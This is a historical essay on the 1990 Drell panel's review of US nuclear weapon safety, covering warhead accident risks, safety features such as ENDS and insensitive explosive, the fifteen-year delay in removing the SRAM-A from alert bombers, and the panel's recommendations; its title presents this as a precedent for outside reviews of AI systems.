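# The 1990 Drell Panel on Nuclear Weapon Safety as a Precedent for Late Outside Reviews of AI Systems

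## Warhead safety features and the weapons that lacked them

The Drell panel was a group of three American physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, who reviewed the safety of US nuclear weapons for Congress in 1990. After the directors of the weapons laboratories raised safety concerns at a hearing, the House Armed Services Committee appointed the panel that May, and its Senate counterpart joined the request. In its public report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, December 1990), the panel found that most of the stockpile had to be modified or retired before it would meet safety criteria dating from 1968. It also found that officials had known of serious problems for at least a decade without addressing them, and that no technical reason remained to delay the main repairs.

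### Two accidents to prevent

The first stage of a warhead is a plutonium core, the pit, inside a shell of chemical high explosive. Normally, detonators set off the shell at several places at almost the same time, the blast squeezes the pit from all sides, and a nuclear chain reaction begins. Stray current that reached the detonators in an accident could start the same sequence and produce a nuclear explosion, possibly a very large one. A crash or fire can also set off the explosive at a random spot, in which case the pit breaks apart instead of imploding evenly and the blast scatters plutonium over the surrounding area.

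Early bombs carried little risk of scattering plutonium, because crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it on the way to the target. Designers gave up capsules in 1957 and began sealing the pit permanently inside the explosive, according to Ray Kidder's *Report to Congress* (1991). Kidder, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote it for several members of Congress who wanted an independent check on the panel's assessment. Before sealed-pit weapons entered the stockpile, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that plutonium would scatter if the explosive went off in a crash, according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

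In January 1966, a B-52 bomber carrying four nuclear bombs collided with its tanker while refuelling over Palomares, Spain, and both aircraft crashed. According to William Stevens's *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), searchers recovered one bomb on land, the Navy raised another from the sea on April 7 after a long search, and the conventional explosive in the other two detonated on impact and released plutonium. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of slightly contaminated soil and vegetation.

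The second case came two years later, on January 21, 1968, near Thule Air Force Base in Greenland. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011), a fire broke out in the navigator's compartment of a B-52, and the aircraft crashed about seven miles from the runway as the pilot tried to make an emergency landing. Fire and impact destroyed all four bombs, their explosive detonated, and plutonium contaminated the sea ice. The clean-up took four months. The Air Force then stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on routine airborne alert.

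Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents 1950-1980* covers 32 accidents and records no nuclear detonation, even a partial one. Palomares and Thule are the only two of the 32 that spread nuclear material widely.

### The 1968 criteria

In March and April 1968, Carl Walske, chairman of the Defense Department's Military Liaison Committee, sent the Atomic Energy Commission the numerical safety limits that still applied in 1990. One limit covers the explosive, and the others cover the rest of the warhead's components.

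One-point safety requires that, if the high explosive detonates at any one point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT not exceed one in a million. The nuclear design must meet this standard without relying on a safing device, such as a mechanical obstruction in the pit.

Because Walske's wording covers a detonation at "any one point," the chance of nuclear yield has to be judged assuming the detonation starts at the worst point. Stevens, who ran the nuclear safety department at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for warheads' electrical systems, recalls that people had previously also counted the odds of an accident starting it there. If a detonation at a particularly bad point had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing nuclear yield, and an accident had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting the detonation at that point, they multiplied the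 two to get one in a million. Stevens distrusted this kind of multiplication because the errors in each estimate compound.

The worst point was hard to find because, until the late 1980s, computers could model a nuclear detonation in only two dimensions. The panel reported that three-dimensional calculations, once they became possible, showed that the older models had been inadequate and sometimes misleading, and that for some warheads the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than anyone had believed. Even then, according to Kidder, laboratories used the calculations only to choose the most severe point to try, and relied on a nuclear test at that point to determine whether the warhead was safe.

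Walske's other limits apply to a premature nuclear detonation caused by component malfunction, before the warhead has received the signal that begins arming:

- in normal environments, one in a billion per warhead lifetime;
- in abnormal environments, one in a million per warhead exposure or accident.

A weapon must remain reliable through the storage, handling and operations classed as "normal", but nobody expects it to work properly after "abnormal" conditions such as a fire or a crash.

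The one-in-a-billion figure came out of a worry about an older requirement, which typically allowed a chance of one in a million. It was unclear whether that meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Stevens writes that Walske saw a critic might read it as per weapon. As the country owned about 10,000 weapons, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion somewhere would then be about one in a hundred, which no official could have defended. At one in a billion per weapon lifetime, the same calculation gives one in 100,000 for the stockpile.

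No record of accidents can confirm probabilities this small. If 32 accidents pass without a nuclear yield, and we treat them as independent and alike, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of a yield is below roughly 9 percent per accident. Thirteen of the 32 involved the old capsule weapons, which weakens the evidence further. The panel wrote that there was "nothing magic" about one in a million, and that confirming such a figure for every contingency was physically impossible. Component tests, analysis and deliberate searching for overlooked accidents could raise confidence in the figure but not confirm it.

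There was no numerical limit for plutonium dispersal, even though this kind of accident had already happened twice. The Energy Department, which had inherited the job of building warheads, adopted a general requirement for measures against dispersal only in October 1990. A study of whether a numerical limit was feasible was due to finish in October 1991.

### Enhanced nuclear detonation safety

Designers had a good answer to the electrical danger by the early 1970s. Enhanced nuclear detonation safety, or ENDS, grew out of work at Sandia after Thule. Its designers accepted that nobody could predict how an ordinary circuit would behave in a fire. Stevens describes how his staff used a computer program to look for the combinations of faults that could turn on a hypothetical electric stove, with switching roughly as complicated as that of an early warhead. There were far too many to examine.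 He also describes experiments that heated printed circuit boards in their protective plastic. Within a certain range of temperatures and times, all the combinations tested were liable to short-circuit, because the plastic chars and begins to conduct, which lets current flow along paths that aren't on any wiring diagram.

ENDS avoids the need to predict all this by putting everything electrical that could set off the warhead inside an exclusion region. Cases and barriers around the region keep out stray current and other outside energy, whatever happens to the wiring beyond them.

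The weapon must still be able to fire when ordered, so the barrier has openings for arming and firing power, which are covered by devices called strong links. Each strong link keeps its circuit open until it receives a particular input that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. One closes when it receives a coded input from the operator, and the other closes only when it senses the motion of a proper flight, such as the right trajectory or spin. The warhead cannot arm until both have closed. Some earlier safing devices had responded to a plain 28-volt signal, which a damaged aircraft could supply by chance.

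A hot enough fire or a hard enough crush will eventually break a strong link too. ENDS therefore includes a weak link, a component essential to firing, such as a capacitor, that is built to fail permanently under milder conditions than the strong links. As the warhead heats up in a fire, the weak link fails first, so the warhead cannot fire even if the strong links fail later. The links sit in the same environment inside the weapon so that they heat up together and fail in the intended order.

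The number behind the design is simple. Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, a journal extract from their report, put the chance that a single strong link fails to isolate the warhead at less than one in a thousand, over a very broad range of accident conditions. One link falls short of the 1968 limit by a factor of a thousand. Two independent links give

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

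which just meets it.

The calculation assumes that the two links fail independently. In general, the chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. Suppose that one in every hundred failures of a link comes from something that also defeats the other, perhaps a crushing blow that bridges both openings. That shared cause alone contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the permitted figure. If every failure were shared, the second link would add no protection and the chance would be one in a thousand. Giving the two links different kinds of input removes one obvious shared cause, and the weak link covers the extremes of heat and crushing at which the one-in-a-thousand figure is no longer believable.

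Sandia developed the Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS) system in 1972, and the first weapon to carry it, the B61-5 bomb, entered the stockpile in 1977. The panel called the system relatively simple and inexpensive.

### Insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits

ENDS does not stop a crash from setting off the explosive directly. The remedy for that is a different explosive. The table gives the comparison that Drell and colleagues published; most of the figures are approximate.

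| | Conventional high explosive | Insensitive high explosive (IHE) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest explosive charge that starts a detonation | about 0.001 ounce | more than 4 ounces |
| Diameter below which a detonation dies out | about 0.1 inch | 0.5 inch |
| Shock pressure needed to detonate | 20 kilobars | 90 kilobars |
| Impact speed needed to detonate | 100 miles per hour | 1,200–1,300 miles per hour |

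In the last row, the lower speed is 100 miles per hour, which a loaded bomber passes before it leaves the runway, and the higher is 1,200 miles per hour, well above the speed of sound. The panel judged that conventional explosive would have a high probability of detonating in an aircraft fire or crash, and that IHE would not.

Insensitive high explosive (IHE) holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive, so the same energy requires half as much weight again, and more room. This is tolerable in a bomb, but an artillery shell has to fit a barrel 155 millimetres or 8 inches across, and extra weight reduces a missile's range or the number of warheads it can carry. In 1978 the Senate Armed Services Committee strongly recommended IHE for all future nuclear weapons. In 1983 the Defense and Energy Departments settled on a looser policy that allowed conventional explosive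 where military requirements demanded it, and the Navy used that exception for the W88, a new submarine missile warhead.

The severity of the contamination depends largely on whether the warhead's conventional explosive detonates. A detonation turns plutonium into particles about a micron across, which drift on the wind and lodge in the lungs. A fire without a detonation leaves mostly larger particles that people do not readily inhale. If swallowed, these generally pass through the body quickly and do much less damage. The panel estimated, in the House Armed Services Committee print, that a detonation in one typical warhead could contaminate roughly 100 square kilometres downwind, with clean-up costs starting at around half a billion dollars. It estimated that a fire could contaminate about one square kilometre.

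A fire-resistant pit is meant to prevent contamination of that last square kilometre. A metal shell with a high melting point encases the plutonium and resists corrosion by it when molten. In burning jet fuel, at about 1,000°C, the plutonium may melt, but the shell is designed to hold it for several hours. The shell can fail in three known ways. Detonation of the surrounding explosive destroys it, which is why the panel saw value in such pits mainly for warheads that already had IHE. Burning rocket propellant, at around 2,000°C by Kidder's figure, can melt it. Kidder also pointed out that a crash can puncture it before the fire takes hold. He ranked ENDS and IHE far above fire-resistant pits as protection against scattered plutonium, and the hundredfold difference in area supports his ranking.

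### The stockpile in 1990 and the W69

At the beginning of 1990, thirteen years after ENDS entered service, 52 percent of US nuclear weapons had it. IHE entered service in 1979, and 25 percent of weapons had it by 1990. The panel stated that the weapons without ENDS did not meet the 1968 criteria and would not until they were modified or retired. These weapons made up 48 percent of the stockpile, slightly less than the "majority" that the panel said needed work, so some weapons with ENDS presumably fell short in other ways. The panel put its weapon-by-weapon analysis in a classified section.

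The weapon without ENDS that caused the greatest concern was the W69, the warhead of the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. The missing ENDS is the only specific fault that the panel's public report attributes to the W69. Its other faults appear in a table that Kidder published in July 1991, which graded every warhead type in the stockpile or under development. An A meant that a warhead had ENDS (which he called "enhanced electrical isolation"), IHE and a fire-resistant pit. A B meant the first two, and a C meant ENDS alone. The W69 was one of about a dozen entries that got a D, for having none of the three. Of the warheads then in the stockpile, he wrote, only the W87 missile warhead and the B83 bomb had fire-resistant pits.

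The grades record which safety features a warhead had, not measured probabilities, and Kidder cautioned that weapons without the modern features were not necessarily unsafe. A D does not mean that a warhead failed the one-point test, because the grades do not cover that test. In a burning bomber, though, the W69's missing features would have compounded the danger. Without ENDS, nobody could say with confidence where current would flow once the wiring charred. The conventional explosive might have detonated in the heat and spread plutonium over something like a hundred square kilometres. If the explosive only burned, the pit had no shell designed to contain the molten metal. Even a fire-resistant pit might not have been enough, because the SRAM-A's rocket propellant could have fed the fire.

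The W69 entered the stockpile in 1972, before any weapon had ENDS or IHE, so neither was ready for its designers to install. Kidder told Congress that safety problems generally come from a warhead's design, not from ageing. By that account, the W69 was about as safe in 1990 as when it entered service, and engineers had been objecting to it since 1974.

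## How the SRAM-A stayed on alert bombers from 1974 to 1990

The objections to the W69 began with Bob Peurifoy, an engineer who became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of that year he had reviewed the stockpile's safety in fires and crashes and concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft posed a high risk and needed attention first. Stevens, who worked on Peurifoy's side, gives the fullest account of what followed, and admits that others could read the events differently. The National Security Archive (2022), which got his history declassified, cautions that a complete account would need more on the views of the Pentagon and the military commands.

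### The Fowler letter

Peurifoy wanted to retrofit the older bombs with ENDS. His vice president, Glenn Fowler, agreed, and a colleague presented the idea to Sandia's senior managers on February 1, 1974. Their reactions ranged from indifference to open opposition. Two other vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, argued that a retrofit would imply that Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. They prevailed. Reluctance to admit past error therefore helped delay the retrofit from the start, even at the laboratory that had invented ENDS, though nobody can say how much it mattered compared with the other two arguments.

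In April, Fowler and Peurifoy sought support from Major General Ernest Graves, the Atomic Energy Commission's director of military application, for their proposal, which by then also included IHE. Graves gave them none, so they decided to put their concerns on record. In a letter to Graves dated November 15, 1974, Fowler recommended that the civilian and military agencies retrofit or retire seven types of air-delivered weapon by 1985, and replace four more with new designs. The W69 was on his list. Peurifoy later recalled that the Fowler letter, as it became known, caused an uproar in Washington because it had destroyed "plausible deniability".

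Rebuilding weapons on that scale would take a decade, so Fowler also asked officials to tell the Secretary of Defense about the risk and to keep these weapons off alert except for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". This restriction could be imposed quickly because it needed no new parts or factory time. It was close to what the Secretary finally ordered for the SRAM-A in June 1990.

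### Briefings and studies

Graves visited Sandia with Donald Cotter, a former Sandia manager who now chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee. Stan Spray, who led Sandia's accident tests, showed them weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing, including the charred circuit boards that gave the "burned-board briefing" its name. According to Stevens, both men reportedly reacted so angrily that their comments "defied reason". The National Security Archive suggests they took the briefing as a challenge to their management of the stockpile. Even so, Cotter's own executive secretary, Colonel Richard Brodie, soon moved to require IHE in the B77 bomb, the only new weapon then under development. Safety features in future weapons met much less resistance than changes to weapons already in service.

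Sandia kept giving the briefing for fifteen years. Stevens estimated that about 2,200 people had heard it in some 245 sessions by mid-1985, about 800 of them from outside Sandia. These outsiders included secretaries of the military departments and senior generals. By 1990 the total had reached about 5,000, including roughly 1,800 outsiders if their share of the audience stayed the same. Ignorance therefore explains little of the delay, at least below the very top of the two departments.

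The main official response to Fowler was a joint one-year study of the safety of the entire stockpile, which the Military Liaison Committee approved in May 1975. Stevens describes the government's response as "mostly delaying actions in the guise of requiring detailed safety studies", but he praises the quality of the work, which he attributes to the services and laboratories choosing people for their technical competence. The working groups supported Sandia's basic claim that older weapons would behave unpredictably in a severe accident. The study looks like a way of postponing action because the weapons stayed on alert both while it ran and after it had confirmed the concern.

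### New weapons first

In the fall of 1977 Brodie, who had retired from the Air Force and joined Sandia, used the study's findings to schedule the retirement, retrofit or replacement of each of the weapons of most concern. His plan used only the factory capacity that the Energy Department already planned to have, and it grew into the Stockpile Improvement Program.

The plan reached the Defense Department in September 1978. Six months later the department endorsed its aims in principle but said it preferred replacement and would consider retrofits only if they did not interfere with the production of new weapons. It accepted two of the proposed retrofits, called for more study of ten other weapons and recommended leaving out 17. Only three retrofit programmes went ahead, although according to Stevens, changes in deployment and early retirements over time achieved the objectives for safety,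 security and control. In April 1980 Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, told a House committee that the budget did not include the money requested for the programme.

The best-documented cause of the delay is a 1979 policy that the Defense Department put in writing. The Drell panel's report to the House Armed Services Committee also traced the problem to this policy. Within its budget, the improvement programme had given priority to producing new weapons, and many old ones stayed in the stockpile because replacements were expected.

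Retrofitting the SRAM-A's warheads would have cost little by the standards of the arms programme. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), a history that draws on interviews with Peurifoy and Stevens, gives Peurifoy's rough figure of $100,000 to retrofit one weapon. The Air Force said that manufacturers had produced 1,500 SRAM-As, according to the Roanoke Times' *Cheney Grounds Missiles Plutonium-Hazard Study Ordered* (1990). At Peurifoy's price, retrofitting all their warheads would have cost $150 million, whereas Schlosser describes a 1979 Air Force plan to spend at least $10 billion on equipping B-52s with cruise missiles. The $150 million is only an indication, since Peurifoy's figure was not specific to the W69, and changing the explosive as well as the electrical system could have cost far more.

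### Grand Forks and the Air Force's case

On September 15, 1980, a B-52 on alert at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota caught fire while carrying twelve nuclear weapons, including SRAM-As. The wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, director of the Livermore laboratory, told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that if the wind had blown the other way, the accident could have been worse than Chernobyl.

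That looks exaggerated for scattered plutonium alone. The Drell panel estimated that each detonating warhead would contaminate about 100 square kilometres. All twelve would therefore have contaminated at most 1,200 square kilometres, less than half the area of the 30-kilometre zone that Soviet authorities evacuated around Chernobyl. The contamination would still have been far larger than at Palomares or Thule, and it would have been in the United States.

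In January 1981, after the fire, Peurifoy briefed the Air Force's inspector general, Major General Howard Leaf. Leaf's interest led to better fire-fighting at bomber bases and new procedures for starting the engines of B-52s on alert. Leaf also asked a consultant, Harold Smith, to check Sandia's claim that burning weapons were unpredictable. Smith disagreed and considered fire damage a question of reliability rather than safety. He expected the damaged wiring to short to ground, which would keep electrical power away from the critical components and leave the weapon a dud.

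Stevens calls Smith's view "incredibly naïve", and Sandia's tests are evidence against it. Charred circuit boards had begun to conduct electricity along new paths, and Smith was right only if every such path was harmless. Even if he was right about the wiring, his argument addressed only an accidental nuclear explosion, not the risk that a fire would set off the W69's conventional explosive and scatter plutonium.

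By the end of the 1980s the Air Force nevertheless had a serious case for leaving the SRAM-A in place. Fire procedures had improved. No American nuclear weapon had scattered plutonium since 1968, and the Drell panel commended the two departments for that record. After a formal review in the summer of 1989, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved changes to how crews handled the missile. The SRAM II, a new missile with a safer warhead called the W89, was due in 1993, so any retrofit would have served for only a few years. Removing the SRAM-A would also have deprived bombers of a weapon they could use against radar stations and anti-aircraft sites up to 100 miles away.

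The two accidents that had spread plutonium widely, at Palomares and Thule, both involved bombers in flight. The Air Force stopped routine flights with nuclear weapons in 1968, which accounted for much of the clean record that followed. That record was therefore less reassuring about a fuelled bomber on the ground, like the one at Grand Forks.

Earlier plans to replace the SRAM-A had also failed. Cook and Narath had relied on a promised replacement in 1974. According to a timeline in Stevens's history, officials then terminated one successor, the SRAM-B, after the first B-1 bomber programme was cancelled, and later dropped both another replacement project and a minimum upgrade of the W69. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush cancelled the SRAM II and its warhead, the W89.

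### Two departments and no clear owner

The Energy Department designed and built warheads and shared responsibility for their safety, but the armed forces held the finished weapons and decided how to deploy them. A laboratory that objected to a deployment had to persuade the Energy Department, which then had to persuade the Pentagon.

A 1977 dispute over the B61-5, the first bomb with ENDS, shows how easily a safety objection could be dropped. The Air Force wanted F-4 fighters to carry the bomb with a switch set to bypass one of its two safing devices the whole time they were on alert. Sandia pointed out that stray voltages had occurred on F-4s at least five times in four years, and that one had operated a bomb safety component. Energy Department headquarters took offence and told Sandia to send future comments through a regional office, which had already approved the interim rules without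 consulting Sandia's staff. Sandia dropped the matter, partly because the F-4 was about to be withdrawn from the mission.

The formal rules gave the laboratories little help. The White House had rescinded the presidential directive on the civilian agency's role in weapon safety, and the two departments took about 13 years to negotiate a replacement memorandum, which they signed in 1983. Two years later, a presidential task group chaired by William Clark, a former national security adviser, reviewed the management of the whole weapons programme and used the Stockpile Improvement Program as a case study. Its members were distressed to find that carrying out the improvements had already taken more than five years.

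The Clark review led to the creation of the Nuclear Weapons Council in 1987. Two of the council's three members came from the Defense Department. Acting Energy Department officials held the third seat for most of the council's first three and a half years, because the post that came with the seat had no Senate-confirmed holder.

In February 1988 Peurifoy wrote to the acting official, Troy Wade, inviting the council to Sandia for a briefing on older weapons, but got no reply. In March Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the SRAM-A with the Undersecretary of Energy, who agreed that the problem was serious, said that both cabinet secretaries should have heard about it, and referred Welber back to Wade. Around the end of his term, in early 1989, Welber signed a letter to Wade restating the concern, but nobody answered it. His staff had drafted the letter for the undersecretary, but Welber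 softened the wording and addressed it to Wade to keep on good terms with the office immediately above him.

Welber's letter is the clearest evidence that laboratories held back for fear of upsetting people they depended on, in this case people in the Energy Department. The evidence that they also kept quiet because the military was their customer is less direct. The armed forces set the requirements for new weapons, and Livermore complained in 1977 that the cost of ENDS was pricing new designs "out of the market". A laboratory therefore had reason to avoid quarrels with the military, but this does not show that any director kept silent about the SRAM-A for that reason.

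Secrecy made these obstacles harder to overcome. Peurifoy said he had not known about many accidents because he had no access to the records. The Joint Chiefs did their own study of the stockpile between 1975 and 1977 but did not give Sandia the results, even though a Sandia employee had worked on the study full time. Because the missile's faults were classified, members of Congress and reporters could hardly press for its removal.

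A second review, in 1988, upheld Peurifoy's complaint. The Energy Department hired Gordon Moe, a senior officer of the consulting firm Pacific-Sierra Research, to examine how it managed weapon safety. Moe's group increasingly focused on the SRAM-A as the clearest example of the problems. It concluded that "attention to safety has waned" and that the chance of an accident would remain unacceptably high until officials resolved the issues. The review was not wholly independent, since Peurifoy was its technical adviser and Moe had begun his career at Sandia. Moe briefed officials in both departments on the results, but little happened for almost a year.

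### From a senator's visit to Cheney's order

On April 26, 1989, Senator John Glenn of Ohio visited Sandia while campaigning in New Mexico for a colleague. After hearing Peurifoy's briefing, he asked whether the new Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, knew about the problem. Watkins did not, and Glenn, who was about to travel with him, promised to bring it up. Within months, the Energy Department rehired Moe to brief both Watkins and the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney. Fifteen years of briefings had not reached either office before Glenn's chance visit.

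Even then the missile stayed on alert for another year. In the fall of 1989 the Nuclear Weapons Council set up a safety committee, as Moe had recommended, and the committee ordered another study of the SRAM-A. Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who wrote the study's terms, required numerical estimates of risk. The Energy Department had long argued that nobody could calculate these for hardware that behaved unpredictably in a fire. It could not insist on this point, because Stevens expected it to lose a vote along departmental lines five to one.

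Junior officers on the departments' staffs also resisted mentioning the SRAM-A in the annual safety report to the President. The *Washington Post* later reported that the dispute delayed the report for more than three months. Watkins insisted on including the laboratory directors' concerns, and Bush heard about the problem in January 1990, according to a *Post* story carried by the *Roanoke Times* (1990).

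The matter became public on May 23, 1990, when the directors of all three weapons laboratories were asked about weapon safety at a Senate hearing and recommended taking the SRAM-A off alert bombers. Their testimony appeared to surprise the Defense and Energy departments. The subcommittee's chairman, James Exon, said that any reasonable person would want the change made "with all haste". The Undersecretary of Energy thought things were moving that way but wanted to wait for the study, due the following month. An Air Force spokesman replied that "the SRAM-A is a safe weapon system". Two days later, R. Jeffrey Smith of the *Post* reported that the Defense Department had decided to leave the missile on alert, and described the quarrel between the departments.

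Cheney reversed that decision on June 8, 1990, sixteen days after the hearing. He ordered the Air Force to take SRAM-As off its alert bombers until the safety studies were complete. In a statement reported by the Roanoke Times, he called the order a precaution and said the missile posed "no safety hazards to the public". He also mentioned discussions with Watkins and the laboratory directors, and unspecified "additional information". The bombers stayed on alert with their other weapons. The Drell panel had no part in this decision. It did not report until December, and it described the removal as a step the government had already taken.

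Stevens calls it "nonsensical" to credit the laboratory directors with settling the issue. He says the hearing caught them unprepared, and that Narath, who had opposed the retrofit in 1974 and was by then Sandia's president, later claimed to have been "blindsided". Stevens is right that others had done the groundwork. But Cheney had left the missile on alert despite knowing of the problem since 1989, and he acted just over two weeks after the directors spoke in public. The timing suggests that their testimony and the newspaper stories forced a decision that private briefings had not.

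The joint study came out in July and found the missile's safety inadequate. The study is better evidence than Moe's review because a Pentagon official had set its terms and Sandia's specialists had to argue with numbers their own laboratory distrusted. In early December Cheney made the peacetime ban on loading SRAM-As onto alert bombers permanent.

In September 1991, Bush took all American bombers off alert in the same speech that cancelled the SRAM II. Without Cheney's earlier order, the SRAM-A might have stayed on alert bombers for another fifteen months, until that speech. The Air Force retired the missile in 1993.

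## What the panel recommended and what was done

Cheney had taken the SRAM-A off alert six months before the Drell panel reported, and many other old weapons were already due for retirement. The panel could have more influence on the W88, a submarine missile warhead that the Navy had only begun to deploy, and on how the government reviewed its weapons.

### A review with access but no authority

On May 3, 1990, leaders of the House Armed Services Committee asked Energy Secretary James Watkins to give the panel full access to his department, the weapons laboratories and any safety studies in progress. Watkins promised full cooperation and named an official as the panel's contact. The letter appointing Drell, which the committee printed with the panel's report, left the three physicists to organise themselves and decide what the review required. Its only specific request was that they consider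 whether existing safety standards were adequate.

The panel received briefings, including one from the Livermore laboratory on June 19 that supplied its comparison of explosives. Members visited a Trident submarine base in Georgia and a bomber base in North Dakota, but had no chance to see the Army's weapons in the field. They presented their report at a hearing on December 18, about seven months after their appointment. The general findings and recommendations were public, but the assessments of individual weapons stayed secret.

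The panel could only advise the two departments, so its influence depended on Congress and publicity. Stevens called the report the first broad, unclassified account of how the country kept its nuclear weapons safe, and thought the panel members' eminence assured it a wide audience.

None of the three worked for either department, but all knew the weapons programme well. Foster had directed the Livermore laboratory and was then working for the TRW Corporation. He later chaired another panel that reported to Congress on the weapons programme. Drell and Townes were long-time government advisers, as the physicist Frank von Hippel pointed out in *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, an introduction to extracts from the report.

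Some of the recommendations suited the laboratories. The panel wanted more money for their safety research, two competing teams of warhead designers, and a formal right for laboratory directors to take exceptional safety concerns directly to the two Secretaries. A former director might be expected to favour all of this, though the SRAM-A affair was also a good reason to give directors that right. The panel added that its change of priorities need not make the weapons programme larger overall.

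The members of Congress who asked Kidder to check the panel's work also asked that he receive its briefing materials and the laboratory's test records. But he too came from Livermore. Both reviews were done outside the chain of command that had kept the SRAM-A on alert, but within the community that designed the warheads.

### Conflicts of interest and the proposed remedies

The panel attributed part of the delay in fixing old weapons to the make-up of the existing safety committees. Two joint groups examined each weapon system. The armed service that used the weapon always chaired both groups, and most of their members usually reported to that service. The panel called this a career conflict of interest, because a member who objected to a weapon might be obstructing his own superiors.

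The panel found a similar problem in the Nuclear Weapons Council's new safety committee. The committee's members came from the organisations that developed and operated the weapons, had many other duties and were usually not nuclear weapons experts. By law its chairman had to be a serving senior officer. The chairman at the time was a one-star admiral, and some of the members he had to overrule or persuade had two stars. The panel wanted the job opened to civilians.

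The panel's main recommendation was a red team for every weapon in the stockpile or under development, to search for dangers the designers had missed. Los Alamos and Livermore would each lead the examination of the other's warheads. Sandia would look for technical defects in the complete weapon, and a Pentagon agency would examine how crews handled it. No red team member could belong to the team developing the weapon. The red teams would normally work with the designers, but could take an unresolved dispute to the Nuclear Weapons Council and, if necessary, to the two Secretaries.

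The panel also proposed a small advisory committee above the red teams, made up of senior civilians and retired officers with long experience of nuclear weapons. The committee, modeled on a British one, would report directly to both Secretaries, meet perhaps twice a year, and review the annual safety report to the President. Such a committee could have shortened the fifteen years that Peurifoy's warnings took to reach top officials, if its members had chosen to pass them on.

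The panel also recommended that, in a dispute, a weapon's supporters should have to show that it was safe, and that a lack of evidence of danger should not be enough. If the data needed for a judgement did not exist, the Secretaries should be told before they approved the weapon. This rule cannot require proof of a one-in-a-million risk, since the panel considered such proof physically impossible. In practice, it would require experiments and analysis before deployment and leave the Secretaries to decide how much evidence was enough.

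However, the panel also wanted Congress to relax federal restrictions on specialists who took temporary government posts and then returned to their old employers. Few people outside the laboratories and their contractors understood nuclear weapons, so the government could hardly recruit experts without accepting some conflict of interest.

### The artillery shells

Officials could act quickly, as they showed in 1990 with nuclear artillery shells. The panel's public report did not name the warheads that the new three-dimensional calculations had shown to be riskier than expected. But in September 1990, Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a preliminary report for another House committee, identified three types of shell, the W48, W79 and W82, that did not entirely meet nuclear safety requirements.

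Von Hippel explained that artillery shells were vulnerable because they are narrow. A narrow shell has little room for the explosive that compresses the plutonium, so the core has to start closer to a chain reaction. An accidental detonation at one point can then produce a nuclear yield with less compression.

Kidder understood that interim measures had made the shells one-point safe by September. A permanent retrofit would need no nuclear tests. The panel called the response exemplary. The problem with the shells was probably easier to resolve than the one with the SRAM-A because the new calculations pointed to a definite fault and the Army could have it repaired without giving up the weapon.

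Kidder did not describe the interim measures. One available technique, mechanical safing, keeps an obstruction in the hollow core until shortly before use. Kidder thought the 1968 rule against relying on such a device might need changing, because a device that also protects against detonation at several points could make a warhead safer than one that passes the test without one. The panel also wanted the rule re-examined.

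### The W88

The Trident II missile could carry eight W88 warheads. To fit three rocket stages inside a submarine's hull, its designers put the warheads in a ring around the third-stage motor instead of on top of it. The motor burned a high-energy propellant that could detonate, and the warheads contained conventional explosive.

The panel worried about an accident while a crane loaded the missile into a submarine. If the third-stage motor detonated, its fragments could strike the sides of the warheads and set off their explosive, scattering plutonium or possibly producing a nuclear yield. The fragments might hit one warhead in several places at once, which the one-point test does not cover, so a warhead could pass the test and still be dangerous.

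When officials chose the W88's explosive in 1983, IHE was available. They judged that it would add almost no safety, because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places. They also wanted the missile to reach its maximum range with a full load. According to the House Armed Services Committee, IHE would have forced the Navy to accept one of three losses:

- a modest reduction in the explosive power of each warhead;
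- a reduction of perhaps 10 percent in maximum range;
- seven warheads on each missile instead of eight.

A safer propellant for the third stage would have reduced the missile's maximum range by less than 4 percent. It ignites about as easily as the high-energy propellant in use but is much harder to detonate. The smallest charge that might detonate it is more than 350 ounces, compared with about a thousandth of an ounce for the high-energy propellant.

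These losses looked smaller in 1990 than in 1983. The panel expected arms control treaties to reduce the number of warheads on each missile. Carrying fewer warheads, a Trident II with IHE, the safer propellant and fire-resistant pits could fly farther than the existing version. The Energy Department had also shut the Rocky Flats plant, which made new pits, and the halt in production gave the government time to reconsider the design.

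Even so, the panel did not recommend a redesign. It asked for an immediate policy review of missiles without these safety features. For the W88, it called for better accident data, estimates of cost and delay, and a fresh look at military needs. These recommendations were consistent with the panel's view that evidence should come before decisions, and they left the decision with the departments that had chosen the design.

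### Kidder's disagreement and the test ban

Kidder agreed with the panel about most of the stockpile's faults but was less worried about the W88. In September 1990 he wrote that safety tests so far suggested it met current requirements, and that insensitive high explosive would be an improvement but wasn't necessary. The panel thought there was too little data to tell how well, or even whether, the W88 met modern standards. By July 1991 Kidder supported the in-depth review the panel wanted, but he complained that the panel had largely overlooked the W76, an older Trident warhead that raised the same concerns and was deployed in far greater numbers.

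The larger disagreement between the panel and Kidder was about how much further safety was worth pursuing. The panel wanted all bombs and cruise missiles on aircraft to have insensitive high explosive and fire-resistant pits. It also wanted the laboratories to study radically safer designs, such as a warhead that keeps its plutonium apart from the explosive until arming. Kidder replied that the laboratories had worked on such separation for at least 15 years without a practical result. He said it would make warheads heavier and more complex, and would take a very large number of nuclear tests.

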